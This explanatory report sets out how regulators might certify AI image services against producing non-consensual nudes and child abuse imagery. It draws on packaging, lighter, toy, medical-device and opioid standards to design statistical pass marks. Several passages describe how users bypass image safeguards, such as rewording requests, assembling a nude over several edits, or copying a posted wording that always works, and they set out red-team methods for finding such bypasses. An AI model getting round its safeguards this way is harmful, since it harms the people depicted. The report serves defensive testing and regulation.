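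The number of children depends on how clear the result is. These are the marks for the first five minutes:

| Children tested so far | Openings to pass | Openings that require another 50 children | Openings to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 10 | 11 or more |
| 100 | 4 to 10 | 11 to 18 | 19 or more |
| 150 | 11 to 18 | 19 to 25 | 26 or more |
| 200 | 19 to 30 | none | 31 or more |

Three openings among 50 children is 6%, well below the permitted 15%. This margin allows for luck, because if 15% of all children could open a package, a group of 50 would produce three or fewer openings less than one time in 20. At 200 children there is no margin, because 30 openings is exactly 15%. A package right at the limit has a roughly even chance of passing a test of that size.

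The demonstration halfway through the test resembles someone posting online a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The pass mark allows the share of children who open the bottle to rise by only five percentage points after the demonstration, from 15% to 20%. A bottle can meet this mark because opening it takes strength and coordination that a small child lacks even after watching an adult, but copying a prompt doesn't require either.

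#### The test with older adults

A package that nobody could open would pass the children's test, so the rules also require a test with 100 adults aged 50 to 70. Each adult gets five minutes to open and close the package, then one minute to do the same with an identical one. At least 90 must succeed both times. If someone cannot open the package in the first five minutes, testers hand them two ordinary containers, and replace them if they cannot handle these either.

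The adult panel used to consist of people aged 18 to 45, who had five minutes with a single package. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) changed the test because many people were bypassing the child-resistant packaging at home. Its *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) cites a survey of about 3,000 consumers, in which 42% of the 313 people who left caps off and 59% of the 232 who replaced them with ordinary caps did so because the packaging was difficult to use. Typical packages had passed the old test, yet between 22% and 64% of 800 younger adults found them difficult, depending on the type.

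Five minutes was far longer than people would spend opening a bottle at home. In the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *CPSC Votes To Make Packaging Child Resistant And Easy To Open* (1995), Ann Brown, the agency's chair, made the safety argument that packaging does not achieve its purpose if adults leave the caps off because they are too hard to use.

An over-blocking test can repeat the old adult panel's mistake by letting testers reword a legitimate request until the service accepts it. Almost every service would then look convenient. The example service's test should count a legitimate request as refused if the first ordinary wording fails, because many customers will not keep rewording a request.

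### Cigarette lighters

Testers can't safely give a four-year-old a working lighter, so the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety Standard for Cigarette Lighters* has them use a surrogate with no fuel, which makes a sound or shows a signal whenever a real lighter would have produced a flame. The surrogate must match a real lighter in everything that affects child resistance, including the force needed to operate it. Testers of image services have no equally good substitute for CSAM.

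Each panel has 100 children, about two-thirds of them boys, and the test again has two five-minute periods with a demonstration in between. At least 85% of the children must fail to operate the lighter over the full ten minutes, which is stricter than the packaging rule. A lighter passes if no more than 10 children succeed and fails if 19 or more do. A result of 11 to 18 requires a second panel, and the lighter then passes if no more than 30 of the 200 children succeed. The CPSC rejected a 90% mark because many firms could not have met it. This kind of reasoning is part of deciding how much harm is acceptable.

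Besides passing the test with children, a lighter's child-resistant mechanism must reset itself after each use, last as long as the lighter and be hard to override. An image editor needs the equivalent of a reset, because a filter that checks only the first request in a conversation can miss a nude that the user assembles over five edits. Manufacturers must also repeat the children's test after any change that could make the lighter easier for a child to operate.

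### What the rules did to fires and poisonings

*Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard* (Smith, Greene and Singh, 2002) compared fires before and after the lighter rule. Fires from all causes had been falling, so a simple count would have given the rule too much credit. The study therefore used fires started by children aged five and over as a comparison, since the rule was not designed to stop those children.

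In 1985–87, children under five started 80 of the 113 cigarette-lighter fires in the sample, or 71%. In 1997–99, they started 144 of 298, or 48%. Adjusted for population changes, the odds ratio was 0.42, meaning the younger group started 58% fewer fires than the trend among older children would have predicted. The 95% confidence interval is 0.23 to 0.62, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 77%. Applied to national figures for 1998, the central estimate implies that about 3,300 fires and 100 deaths were prevented that year.

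This is fairly strong evidence, although it depends on nothing else having affected the two age groups differently. If the new lighters also stopped some five-year-olds, the true effect was larger.

The 58% is well below the 85% in the test, but they measure different things. Some children could not work the old lighters either, and a child at home may have much longer than ten minutes. Lighters also change after they leave the factory. Investigators for Smith and colleagues' study collected 69 disposable lighters from fires started by children under five. Ten had no child-resistant mechanism, and somebody had defeated the mechanism on 13 of the other 59. A regulator should likewise not expect a test's bypass rate to predict how many fake nudes circulate.

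The evidence on packaging is harder to interpret. In *Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children*, Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues call child-resistant packaging a notable public health success because deaths from accidental medicine poisoning fell significantly after the law. The CPSC's consent form for adult volunteers includes an estimate that prescription medicine packaging may have saved more than 350 children since 1974, but it does not explain the calculation. The effect on aspirin poisonings is disputed. Parents who believe a bottle is childproof may leave it within reach, which can offset some of the benefit.

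Agarwal and colleagues also studied 4,496 calls to five US poison centres, made over eight months in 2017, about young children who had got at tablets or capsules unsupervised. In 51.5% of the cases involving prescription medicines, the medicine had already left its original packaging, often because an adult had moved it to a weekly pill organiser as a reminder. The study covers only cases that led to a call, so it doesn't measure how many poisonings the packaging prevented. But it shows that packaging can work as certified and still fail to protect children because adults have taken the pills out. Customers of an image service can similarly bypass its safeguards by taking a refused photograph to a competitor with weaker filters.

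### Toys and foreseeable abuse

Toy makers face a different form of misuse, since small children chew, throw and pull apart their toys. European law requires toys to be safe when children use them as intended or in other foreseeable ways. EN 71-1, the European standard for the mechanical properties of toys, specifies the forces used to test this.

For a typical small toy meant for children under three, the tester drops it five times from 85 cm onto a coated steel plate. The tester then applies a torque of 0.34 newton metres to any part a child could grip and pulls it with a force of 90 newtons, about the weight of 9 kg. For parts no larger than 6 mm, the pull is 50 newtons. The tester puts any piece that comes off into the small-parts cylinder, which is roughly the size of a small child's throat. The cylinder is 31.7 mm wide, with a sloping floor between 25.4 and 57.1 mm deep. If the piece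 fits entirely inside, the toy fails.

US regulators use the same cylinder but different abuse tests. Toys for children under 18 months must survive ten drops from about 1.4 metres, and those for children between 18 months and three years must survive four drops from about 0.9 metres. The pull is weaker than in Europe, at about 44 newtons for the youngest group and 67 for the next. Neither set of numbers is the only correct way to represent how a toddler treats a toy, but both have the advantage that any laboratory can repeat the tests and get much the same result.

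The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025) will replace the current toy directive on 1 August 2030. It brings tighter chemical limits, cybersecurity rules for connected and AI toys, stronger warnings and new duties for online marketplaces, according to Cristal Standards' *EU Published the Regulation on the Safety of Toys* (2025). Manufacturers will also have to create and update a digital product passport, an electronic record of the toy's compliance. The drop heights and pulling forces are in the standard rather than the law, so replacing the directive does not by itself change them.

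An AI tester can also use standard abuse. Before sending each photograph, the tester could crop it, recolour it and reduce its resolution by fixed amounts, and could put each request through the same translation program. But toy tests depend on a physical limit, because a two-year-old can pull only so hard. They also need few samples, because copies of a toy break at about the same force. An image generator can refuse a request once and grant the same request later, so a tester has to count failures over many attempts.

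### How many clean tries are enough

Suppose a service has a true bypass rate of *p* and tries are independent. The chance that *n* tries all fail to produce a prohibited picture is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A tester who sees no bypass in *n* tries can therefore put a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n* on the true rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tries with no bypass, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

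The 95% describes the test's error rate. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, a clean run of 3,000 would happen at most about one time in 20. The chance that a service with a clean run is good enough also depends on how many bad services apply, so it need not be 95%.

Requiring a test run with no failures is simple, but good services can fail it by chance. A regulator that allows a few failures in a longer test can protect the public equally well and wrongly fail fewer good services. With 4 failures in 10,000 tries, for example, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.092%, still below 0.1%.

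| True bypass rate | Chance of no failures in 3,000 tries | Chance of at most 4 failures in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | over 99% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | 95% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3% |

The short test rejects almost half of the services that are five times better than the limit. The long test rejects about one in 20 of them and is slightly less likely to pass a service right at the limit. Testers can stop the long test at the fifth failure, since the service can no longer pass, and this limits the number of prohibited pictures produced. A service with a bypass rate of 1 in 100 would usually reach its fifth failure after about 500 tries.

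Stopping early for a pass needs more care because it gives a service a second chance to pass by luck. If a regulator accepted either no failures in 3,000 or at most 4 in 10,000, a service with a failure rate exactly at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would have about a 7% chance of passing. Retakes cause the same problem on a larger scale. If that service's provider could retake the long test ten times, it would have about a one-in-four chance of passing at least once. A regulator should therefore allow a retake only after the provider has changed the safeguards, and should publish the failed results.

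Manufacturers raised a similar problem with the adult packaging test, pointing out that a package would need a true success rate of about 95% to pass a 90% mark consistently. The CPSC's staff proposed testing up to 400 adults in borderline cases, but the agency kept the single panel of 100 after companies objected to the burden. With that panel, a package that exactly 90% of adults can use passes about 58% of the time. Automated requests cost far less than panels of older adults, so an AI regulator has less reason to accept such an uncertain result.

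### What repeated tries do to a small rate

A low bypass rate per try can still mean a high risk per user, because a user can try many times. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a bypass rate of 3%, close to the confirmed rate for GPT-Image-2 in the White Circle test, a user has a 46% chance of getting a prohibited picture in 20 tries and a 95% chance in 100.

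The packaging test counts children instead of attempts, which makes this calculation unnecessary. A child who twists a cap forty times and opens it on the last twist counts as one failure of the package, so the result already includes the effects of persistence and learning. The persistent-user limit for the example service also counts users, so testers don't have to assume that the tries are independent.

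### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Testers who know how often a grader misses prohibited pictures and how often it flags lawful ones can correct the result:

True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of prohibited pictures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of lawful pictures that it does not flag. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% flags 2% of the results. The true rate is then (0.02 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. In a test with 10,000 results, about 112 would be prohibited. The grader would flag 101 of them and 99 lawful ones, a total of 200.

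The correction stops being useful at the failure rates that matter for certification. With a specificity of 99%, this grader would flag 100 of every 10,000 pictures from a perfectly safe service, ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000. A small error in the estimated specificity would decide the result. If the true specificity were 98.9%, the grader would add ten false flags, as many as the real failures at the limit. Human review of every flagged picture removes most of the false flags.

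Testers should also allow for the violating pictures they miss. If the whole procedure finds 90% of violations, they should divide the upper limit by 0.9. Four confirmed failures in 10,000 then give an upper limit of about 0.102%, just above the pass mark, while three give about 0.086%, which is low enough. If the procedure finds only 70%, a system can pass with at most two confirmed failures.

### When the tries are not independent

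The packaging rules limit how many children may come from one nursery and how many one tester may test. Children from the same nursery may have played with the same kinds of bottle, so fifty children from one nursery provide less information than fifty from five. One tester may also be more encouraging than another.

The same applies to photographs. The example certificate was based on 10,000 attempts by 200 volunteers, or 50 each. If a filter handles one volunteer's pictures badly, many of that person's 50 attempts may fail. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts per person and *r* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 10,000 attempts count as about 2,900 independent ones. Even with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would then be slightly above 1 in 1,000, so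 the certificate's two failures would be too many.

Using more people solves most of this problem. With 2,000 volunteers making five attempts each, the same correlation leaves the 10,000 attempts equivalent to about 8,300 independent ones. Five attempts is also the number allowed for a casual user, so each volunteer's photograph can represent one casual user. Recruiting 2,000 people would take a lot of work, but a testing body could use the same large pool of volunteers to test many services, with new photographs each time.

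#### One general bypass

A larger sample does not help against a general bypass, a method that works for nearly everybody who uses it. Two services may each fail in 3% of test attempts, one because every request has a 3% chance of succeeding, and the other because 3% of wordings always succeed and the rest never do. Their test results look identical, but a user of the second service who learns one of those wordings will succeed every time.

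The 3/*n* formula is valid only if future requests resemble those in the test, and a public post changes how people word them. Suppose one wording always bypasses the safeguard but accounts for only 1 in 100,000 prohibited requests. A test with 10,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including it. If 5% of the people making such requests copy it from a post, as in the earlier example, its contribution to the bypass rate rises from 0.001% to 5%.

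A regulator therefore needs a separate search for general bypasses, and can recognise one by borrowing the demonstration from the packaging test. When an expert finds a method that works, the testers write it down in plain words and give it to people with no special skill, who try it 50 times on new photographs. If they succeed at least five times, the method counts as general. A method that works one time in five would almost always reach this number, and one that works one time in 100 almost never would.

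### A pass rule for the example service

The experts attack the service first. If they find a general bypass, the provider must close it within the time the requirement allows, and the testers then check that it no longer works. The testers draw the samples described below only after this step, so that the results apply to the repaired service.

| Test | Sample | Passes with at most | Limit to establish |
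|---|---|---|---|
| Casual users, NCII | 10,000 attempts, five for each of 2,000 volunteers | 3 confirmed failures | 1 in 1,000 attempts |
| Casual users, CSAM | 100,000 attempts by authorised testers | 3 confirmed failures | 1 in 10,000 attempts |
| Persistent users, NCII | 200 simulated users, up to 100 tries each | 3 successful users | 1 in 20 users |
| Persistent users, CSAM | 2,000 simulated users, up to 100 tries each, by authorised testers | 3 successful users | 1 in 200 users |
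| Ordinary legitimate requests | 100,000 requests | 38 refusals | 1 in 2,000 requests |
| Legitimate requests close to the limit | 2,000 requests | 29 refusals | 1 in 50 requests |

The confidence level is 95% throughout, and the service must pass every row. In the four prevention tests, a service at the limit would produce about ten failures, so allowing only three leaves room for a grading procedure that misses 10% of violations and for some similarity between attempts. If the procedure misses more, or the attempts are more alike, the testers must lower the permitted number or enlarge the sample.

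Testers without legal authorisation for the CSAM rows can use the earlier test of the prompt classifier with 40,000 requests. If four get through, that set still meets the limit of 1 in 10,000. But to conclude with 95% confidence that the limit also holds for other requests of the same kind, testers need none of the 40,000 to get through.

The over-blocking samples can be large because legitimate requests harm nobody and, at four cents a picture, 100,000 of them would cost about $4,000. A large sample also makes good providers less likely to fail by chance. A service that wrongly refuses 1 in 4,000 ordinary requests, half the permitted rate, would pass this test more than 99% of the time. If the test used 20,000 requests and allowed at most four refusals, the same service would pass only about 44% of the time.

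To be confident of a certificate, a provider needs true rates well below the limits. If its rates are a fifth of the limits, it has about an 89% chance of passing each prevention test but only about a 63% chance of passing all four. At a tenth of the limits, its chance of passing all four is about 95%. A regulator that finds this too demanding can use larger samples, which would let providers pass with rates closer to the limits without making it easier for a bad service to pass.

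The testers should also read the failures they count. Three prohibited pictures from unrelated requests are consistent with a low bypass rate, but three from the same odd phrase may be the first sign of a general bypass. In that case, the unskilled testers should try the phrase before anyone signs the certificate.

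## Deciding how much residual misuse is acceptable

A service can pass every one of these tests and still produce fake nudes. At a bypass rate of 1 in 1,000, the example service turns 10,000 prohibited requests a day into 10 prohibited pictures. Engineers can estimate the effects on the people pictured and on customers who want a capable editor. But whether 10 is too many depends on how much weight people give each group, which is a value judgement that a regulator can't settle by calculation.

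Medical regulators openly judge how much harm is acceptable, because nearly every treatment harms somebody. They expect a manufacturer to write down which risks it considers acceptable before its product goes on sale.

### Acceptable risk in medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. It defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", so a safe device may still injure people.

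A medical device manufacturer's top management sets the policy on which risks are acceptable, as van Vroonhoven explains in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. Van Vroonhoven works for the device maker Philips and led the group responsible for the standard. The policy must take account of the law, relevant standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of those affected. Before assessing a device's risks, the manufacturer writes criteria for that device into a plan, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria to fit the results. The assessment covers foreseeable misuse, including intentional misuse.

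Many manufacturers use a chart with severity along one side, for example from minor to fatal, and probability along the other, from improbable to frequent. They classify each square as negligible, unacceptable or in need of further work. Probability can be expressed per use, per device, per hour or within a population, and for an image service the choice of measure could decide the result. The same service could have a failure rate of one in 1,000 attempts, which sounds remote, and produce 3,650 prohibited pictures a year, which sounds frequent.

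The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which it defines as without making the balance of benefit and risk worse. An infusion pump that sounded an alarm at every tiny change in flow would catch more faults, but nurses might start ignoring the alarm. The manufacturer should stop before that point, and the remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Image filters reach a similar point when most of the additional pictures blocked by a stricter threshold are lawful.

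But patients receive the benefit of a medical device as well as bearing most of its risk, and they can usually refuse it. The benefits of an image editor go to its customers, while the harm falls on people who may never have heard of it. The Medical Device Regulation has a somewhat closer rule for certain products without a medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses. These must present either no risk or no more than the maximum acceptable risk consistent with a high level of protection. The rule is stricter because these products have no medical benefit to offset the risk, but it doesn't define the maximum, and people who wear coloured lenses have at least chosen to do so.

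ISO 14971 also leaves much of the judgement to the company that sells the product. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, object that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly lets the provider alone decide whether a risk is acceptable. Their objection is especially strong for image services, because the provider earns money from customers and none from victims. A public authority should therefore set the limit on residual misuse.

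#### Whether cost may count

European regulators and the medical device industry disagreed for years about whether "as far as possible" allows a manufacturer to consider cost. An annex to the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 described reducing risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which includes an economic element. The European Commission formally objected in 2010. The 2012 European edition kept the standard's requirements but added annexes stating that EU law did not allow economic considerations.

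A working group of certification bodies and industry associations replied in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). It argued that a strict reading gave manufacturers no point at which to stop adding safety measures and could make devices unaffordable. It also cited a recital in the 1993 device directive that allowed "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection. It proposed letting manufacturers stop once they met a harmonised standard or, if none existed, another recognised standard. Without any standard, they could rely on past data, best medical practice and the state of the art. They could also stop when further measures would not improve safety.

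Several members of the group worked for device makers, which had an interest in the answer, and the Commission did not accept the paper. But the paper also rejected trading safety against business interests, so the two sides were closer than the dispute suggests. The 2019 edition of the standard removed the annex behind much of the disagreement, according to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*. The Medical Device Regulation now provides a stopping point without mentioning cost, though cost may still matter indirectly, since a safety measure that made treatment too expensive for patients would reduce the device's benefit.

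The word "reasonable" in the AI Act seems to leave more room to consider cost. Suppose a second output classifier would cost the example service a tenth of a cent per request, or €10,000 a day, and would prevent 5 of the 10 prohibited pictures produced each day, at €2,000 per prevented picture. If the service earns two cents per request, or €200,000 a day, that cost would be hard to call unreasonable. At €200,000 per prevented picture, the provider would have a much stronger case that the cost was unreasonable. The regulator should compare the cost with the harm prevented, not with the provider's finances, because otherwise the poorest companies could offer the least protection.

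### Accuracy thresholds for an AI eye test

Medical researchers also turn judgements about acceptable error into numbers. IDx-DR is an AI system that looks for diabetic eye damage, which can lead to blindness. It decides, without a doctor checking the images, whether a patient needs to see an eye specialist. Like a safeguard, it can make two kinds of error, missing a patient who has the disease or referring one who doesn't need a specialist.

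*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no previous diagnosis of diabetic eye disease at ten US primary care clinics. Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography photographed the participants' eyes after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same eyes, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without knowing the system's answers. An outside company locked the software before the trial and denied the manufacturer access to it and the results until the trial ended.

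The researchers discussed the thresholds with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and fixed them in advance. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The targets were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

| Measure | Minimum to rule out | Target | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of diseased patients found | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
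| Specificity: share of other patients cleared | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues say both targets were exceeded. For specificity, the lower end of the confidence interval is above the target. For sensitivity, only the estimate is above the target, and the true value could plausibly be 82%. A regulator of image services should therefore state whether the estimate or its confidence limit must meet the pass mark. The limits for the example service apply to the confidence limit, which is stricter.

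To test how much missing data could have changed the result, the researchers assumed that the AI had been wrong about all forty participants who had no complete grading from the reading centre. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, still above the minimum.

The system missed 25 of the 198 patients with the disease. The FDA still authorised it, and there are good reasons to accept this. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, and in earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining patients directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. The missed cases were also mostly less urgent, as the system found 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. A patient referred wrongly has to visit a specialist, who can correct the mistake before any treatment.

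In a laboratory test, an almost identical system had found 97% of cases. The trial's reference images covered more of the retina, and newly trained staff took the pictures given to the AI. These differences probably explain much of the drop. A provider's laboratory results for an image classifier deserve similar caution. The manufacturer funded the trial and the lead researcher was a shareholder, so outside control of the software and data made the results much more credible.

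The developers later adapted the system to a cheaper handheld camera and tested it again. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) reports that the 626-participant trial met all its endpoints, which the researchers had again set in advance.

Regulators of image services can copy the procedure but not the percentages. If filters missed 13% of prohibited requests, the example service would make about 1,300 prohibited pictures a day. Each of those pictures would be a new harm produced by the service, whereas a patient whom IDx-DR misses already has the disease. Users can also reword their requests to get past a filter, a problem that screening for eye disease doesn't have.

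### Painkillers that resist abuse

Opioid painkillers are a closer precedent because some users deliberately defeat their protection. They crush slow-release tablets to get the whole dose at once, then snort or inject it. Manufacturers have developed tablets that resist crushing, turn into gel in water, or release a drug that blocks the opioid when somebody tampers with them.

The FDA accepts in its 2015 guidance to manufacturers, *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids*, that "abuse-deterrent does not mean abuse-proof". A tablet has to release its drug in the patient's body, so some people may always find a way to abuse it. AI image editors have the same difficulty, because abusers exploit the same ability to draw lifelike people that customers want.

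The guidance divides the evidence into four categories. The last column below gives a rough equivalent for an image service.

| Category | What researchers do | Equivalent for an image service |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Laboratory | Try to crush, dissolve or extract the drug, starting with simple tools such as spoons and coffee grinders | Red-team attacks of increasing difficulty |
| 2. Drug levels | Measure how much of the drug reaches the blood, and how fast, after tampering | Judge how lifelike and recognisable the pictures from successful attacks are |
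| 3. Appeal to users | Ask experienced recreational users how much they like the tampered product compared with an ordinary one | Study whether people who might misuse the service would still find it worthwhile |
| 4. After release | Measure changes in abuse, addiction, overdoses and deaths | Measure changes in the number of victims and circulating images |

The FDA sets no numerical threshold for any category. It expects products to improve, so a reduction in abuse that is meaningful today may not be meaningful in a few years. It compares each new product with those already on sale, so a tablet that is easier to tamper with than an approved competitor may not qualify for an abuse-deterrent label.

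However, the manufacturer has to choose a number before the third kind of study. Volunteers rate how much they like a drug on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. If they give the ordinary tablet an average of 90, it scores 40 points above neutral. A manufacturer that committed to a 30% reduction must then show that the new tablet scores more than 12 points lower. A separate analysis can check whether most individual volunteers had a reduction of that size, since the average can fall even if the deterrent does nothing for some of them.

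After laboratory studies, a manufacturer may state on the label that it expects the tablet to deter injection. To state that the tablet has reduced abuse, it needs evidence from after the release. Regulators could apply this distinction to image safeguards. A service that passed a red-team test could claim to resist misuse, but it would need later data on victims to claim that it had reduced misuse.

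#### When abuse moves elsewhere

The drug Opana ER shows why a regulator should look beyond the misuse a safeguard was designed to stop. The FDA approved this slow-release opioid in 2006, and in 2012 its manufacturer, Endo, introduced a version meant to resist crushing. The FDA allowed it on the market but refused it an abuse-deterrent label, because the data did not show that the new version would meaningfully reduce abuse.

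People then began to inject the drug instead of snorting it. The FDA (2017) linked the injections to a serious outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C. A senior FDA official said the change had triggered the largest HIV outbreak in Indiana's history, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *FDA requests first opioid removal from market after abuse sparks HIV outbreak*. In March 2017, outside experts voted 18 to 8 that the drug's benefits no longer outweighed its risks. In June, the FDA asked Endo to withdraw it, the first time the agency had asked for a marketed opioid to be withdrawn because of abuse. Endo agreed in July, as Brennan (2017) reported in *Endo Pulls Opioid From US Market at FDA's Request*.

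The new version might have looked successful in a study that counted only snorting. The FDA now expects generic versions of abuse-deterrent opioids to be "no less abuse deterrent" than the original for every potential route of abuse, according to RAPS's *Abuse-Deterrent Opioids*.

The reformulated version of OxyContin, another opioid, had more ambiguous results. An FDA panel voted 20 to 7 that it had meaningfully reduced snorting or injection (Fierce Pharma, *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*), but most members did not find that it had reduced overall opioid abuse or overdoses (The Hospitalist, 2020). FDA reviewers noted that some people had switched to other opioids, and they could not tell whether the reformulation had benefited public health overall, according to the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills.

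Users of image services can switch too. If the example service blocks typed requests to undress someone, they may try a feature that extends or animates a photograph, or download a model that keeps no records and blocks nothing. A regulator should therefore try to estimate the total number of victims as well as each service's bypass rate.

### From rates to pictures

The effects of a pass mark are easier to judge as daily counts. The following hypothetical settings for the example service assume 10,000 prohibited and 9,990,000 legitimate requests a day.

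| Filter setting | Bypass rate | Prohibited pictures a day | Over-blocking rate | Legitimate requests refused a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3% | 300 | 0.05% | about 5,000 |
| Medium | 0.1% | 10 | 0.5% | about 50,000 |
| Strict | 0.01% | 1 | 1% | about 100,000 |

Moving from the loose to the medium setting prevents 290 pictures a day and adds about 45,000 wrongful refusals, or 155 for each prevented picture. Most people would probably accept 155 customers being unable to edit a holiday photograph if it spares someone a fake nude. The strict setting prevents only nine more pictures and adds about 5,550 wrongful refusals for each. That may still be acceptable, but the decision is much harder.

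The limits for the example service are a bypass rate of 0.1% and an over-blocking rate of 0.05%, and none of the three settings meets both. If no provider could do better, the regulator would have to relax one limit. It should normally relax the over-blocking limit, because a customer can use other software to remove a stranger from a photograph, while a victim can rarely get every copy of a picture deleted.

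The number of attempts can also change with the bypass rate. A strict filter may discourage people from trying. If people hear that 3% of attempts succeed under the loose setting and send three times as many requests, that setting will produce 900 pictures a day instead of 300.

#### Severity, scale and other tools

In recital 11 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council describe NCII as sexual violence that can cause serious and lasting psychological harm. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* adds that men use such images to intimidate women and push them out of public debate. The harm can therefore extend to women who never appear in a picture but decide to keep quiet.

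Setting limits by multiplying the number of pictures by a severity score can give strange results. Suppose 9,000 of the prohibited requests each day seek NCII and 1,000 seek CSAM, and the regulator considers one CSAM image as harmful as ten NCII pictures. With an NCII limit of 1 in 1,000, the service could make nine NCII pictures a day. The same total harm would allow 0.9 CSAM images a day, a limit of about 1 in 1,100. CSAM would get almost the same limit as NCII, despite being considered ten times as harmful, because fewer people request it. A child's protection should not depend on how many people request NCII, which is another reason to keep the two limits separate.

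Limits also need to account for the combined output of small services. A service with only ten prohibited requests a day would produce one prohibited picture every 100 days at a bypass rate of 0.1%. But if a looser limit let 1,000 such services each run at a rate of 1%, together they would produce 100 pictures a day, ten times as many as the example service at its limit. Abusers would also look for the services with the weakest filters.

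Providers may argue, with some truth, that strict safeguards achieve little because users can go elsewhere. If 60% of the attempts blocked by moving from the loose to the medium setting succeeded on another service, the total number of pictures would fall by 116 a day instead of 290. AlgorithmWatch has found that nudification tools sometimes reappear shortly after platforms remove them. But every provider could make this argument, and if regulators accepted it, no service would have to improve. Regulators would do better to act against the other tools too than to allow a higher bypass rate.

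### Four places to set the limit

#### No misuse at all

Many people would consider any limit above zero indefensible for CSAM. If 1,000 of the example service's daily requests seek CSAM, the provisional limit of 1 in 10,000 would let the service produce about 37 such images a year. Nobody has a legitimate interest in these images, and it seems monstrous to give a company an annual quota for them.

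No technical safeguard fully prevents such images, as Seck and Maier point out, so requiring literally zero misuse would outlaw every capable tool for editing photographs of people. That would also restrict lawful expression, including satire, art and health education, and weaken the European Parliament and Council's argument in recital 14 that the bans are proportionate.

Supporters of zero tolerance can answer that if companies cannot make capable image editors safe, they should sell less capable ones. This argument is persuasive for some functions. The example service could refuse to change clothing or bodies in any photograph that might show a child, with little inconvenience to most customers. But it might still mistake a 16-year-old for an adult. Even refusing to edit any photograph of a child would not bring the rate of misuse to zero, and it would stop parents from correcting red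 eyes in birthday pictures.

Zero tolerance works better as a rule about failures the provider knows about. The limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to failures that may remain undetected after testing, and it should never entitle a provider to leave a known bypass method open. Once a provider confirms that its service has made a CSAM image, it should switch off the affected function until it has fixed the cause, even if the bypass rate is well within the limit.

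#### As good as the best competitor

The FDA's comparison with existing products suggests a limit on residual misuse based on the best available practice. Such a limit is achievable by definition, becomes stricter as technology improves, and fits the state-of-the-art requirement in recital 12.

Comparing providers with their competitors could set a very lenient standard, because a whole industry can perform badly. Even the best of the three generators in the White Circle test let through about 3% of the chosen attacks. Companies would also have little reason to invest in better filters if they expected their rivals to do nothing. One ambitious provider could still raise the standard for everyone, but only if the regulator publishes test results and uses the best performer as the benchmark instead of the average. A cheap but effective measure could then quickly become compulsory.

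#### One number for everyone

With a fixed ceiling, providers know what they have to achieve and outsiders can check whether they have. Seck and Maier wanted the law to make clear when safeguards are effective enough, and to require explanations that independent technologists could test. A number also makes the value judgement visible, so that victims' groups and artists can challenge it.

The FDA had a good reason to avoid a numerical ceiling, because a number that is ambitious in 2026 may be lax in 2028. A bypass rate also means little without the test that produced it. Regulators can still set a ceiling if they specify the test and set a review date. A more serious concern is that providers may stop improving once they pass, but the regulator can lower the ceiling when competitors show that a better result is possible.

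#### Only easy bypasses

Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann would exempt systems whose safeguards take considerable effort to bypass, to protect open-source development and place responsibility on those who deliberately remove safeguards. Holding a provider liable for every conceivable misuse could make it withdraw useful tools or block anything close to nudity, which would harm lawful users. Seck and Maier also warn that checking consent can endanger the privacy of vulnerable people, such as sex workers, which is another reason not to demand ever stricter controls.

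The harm to a victim, however, is the same whether the abuser needed ten seconds or two weeks. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann concede that even temporary bypasses can cause significant harm. The person who made the picture may be anonymous or abroad, so the provider may be the only party that can prevent the next one. Supporters of the narrower rule can respond that fining the provider does not undo the harm, and that no company can foresee every way around its safeguards.

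The effort required for a bypass is a convincing defence when the method is new and difficult, but not once the provider knows about the method or somebody has posted it online. Effort is therefore a fair basis for deciding when a provider becomes liable for a bypass, but the provider should still have to close the bypass afterwards.

### A decision for the example service

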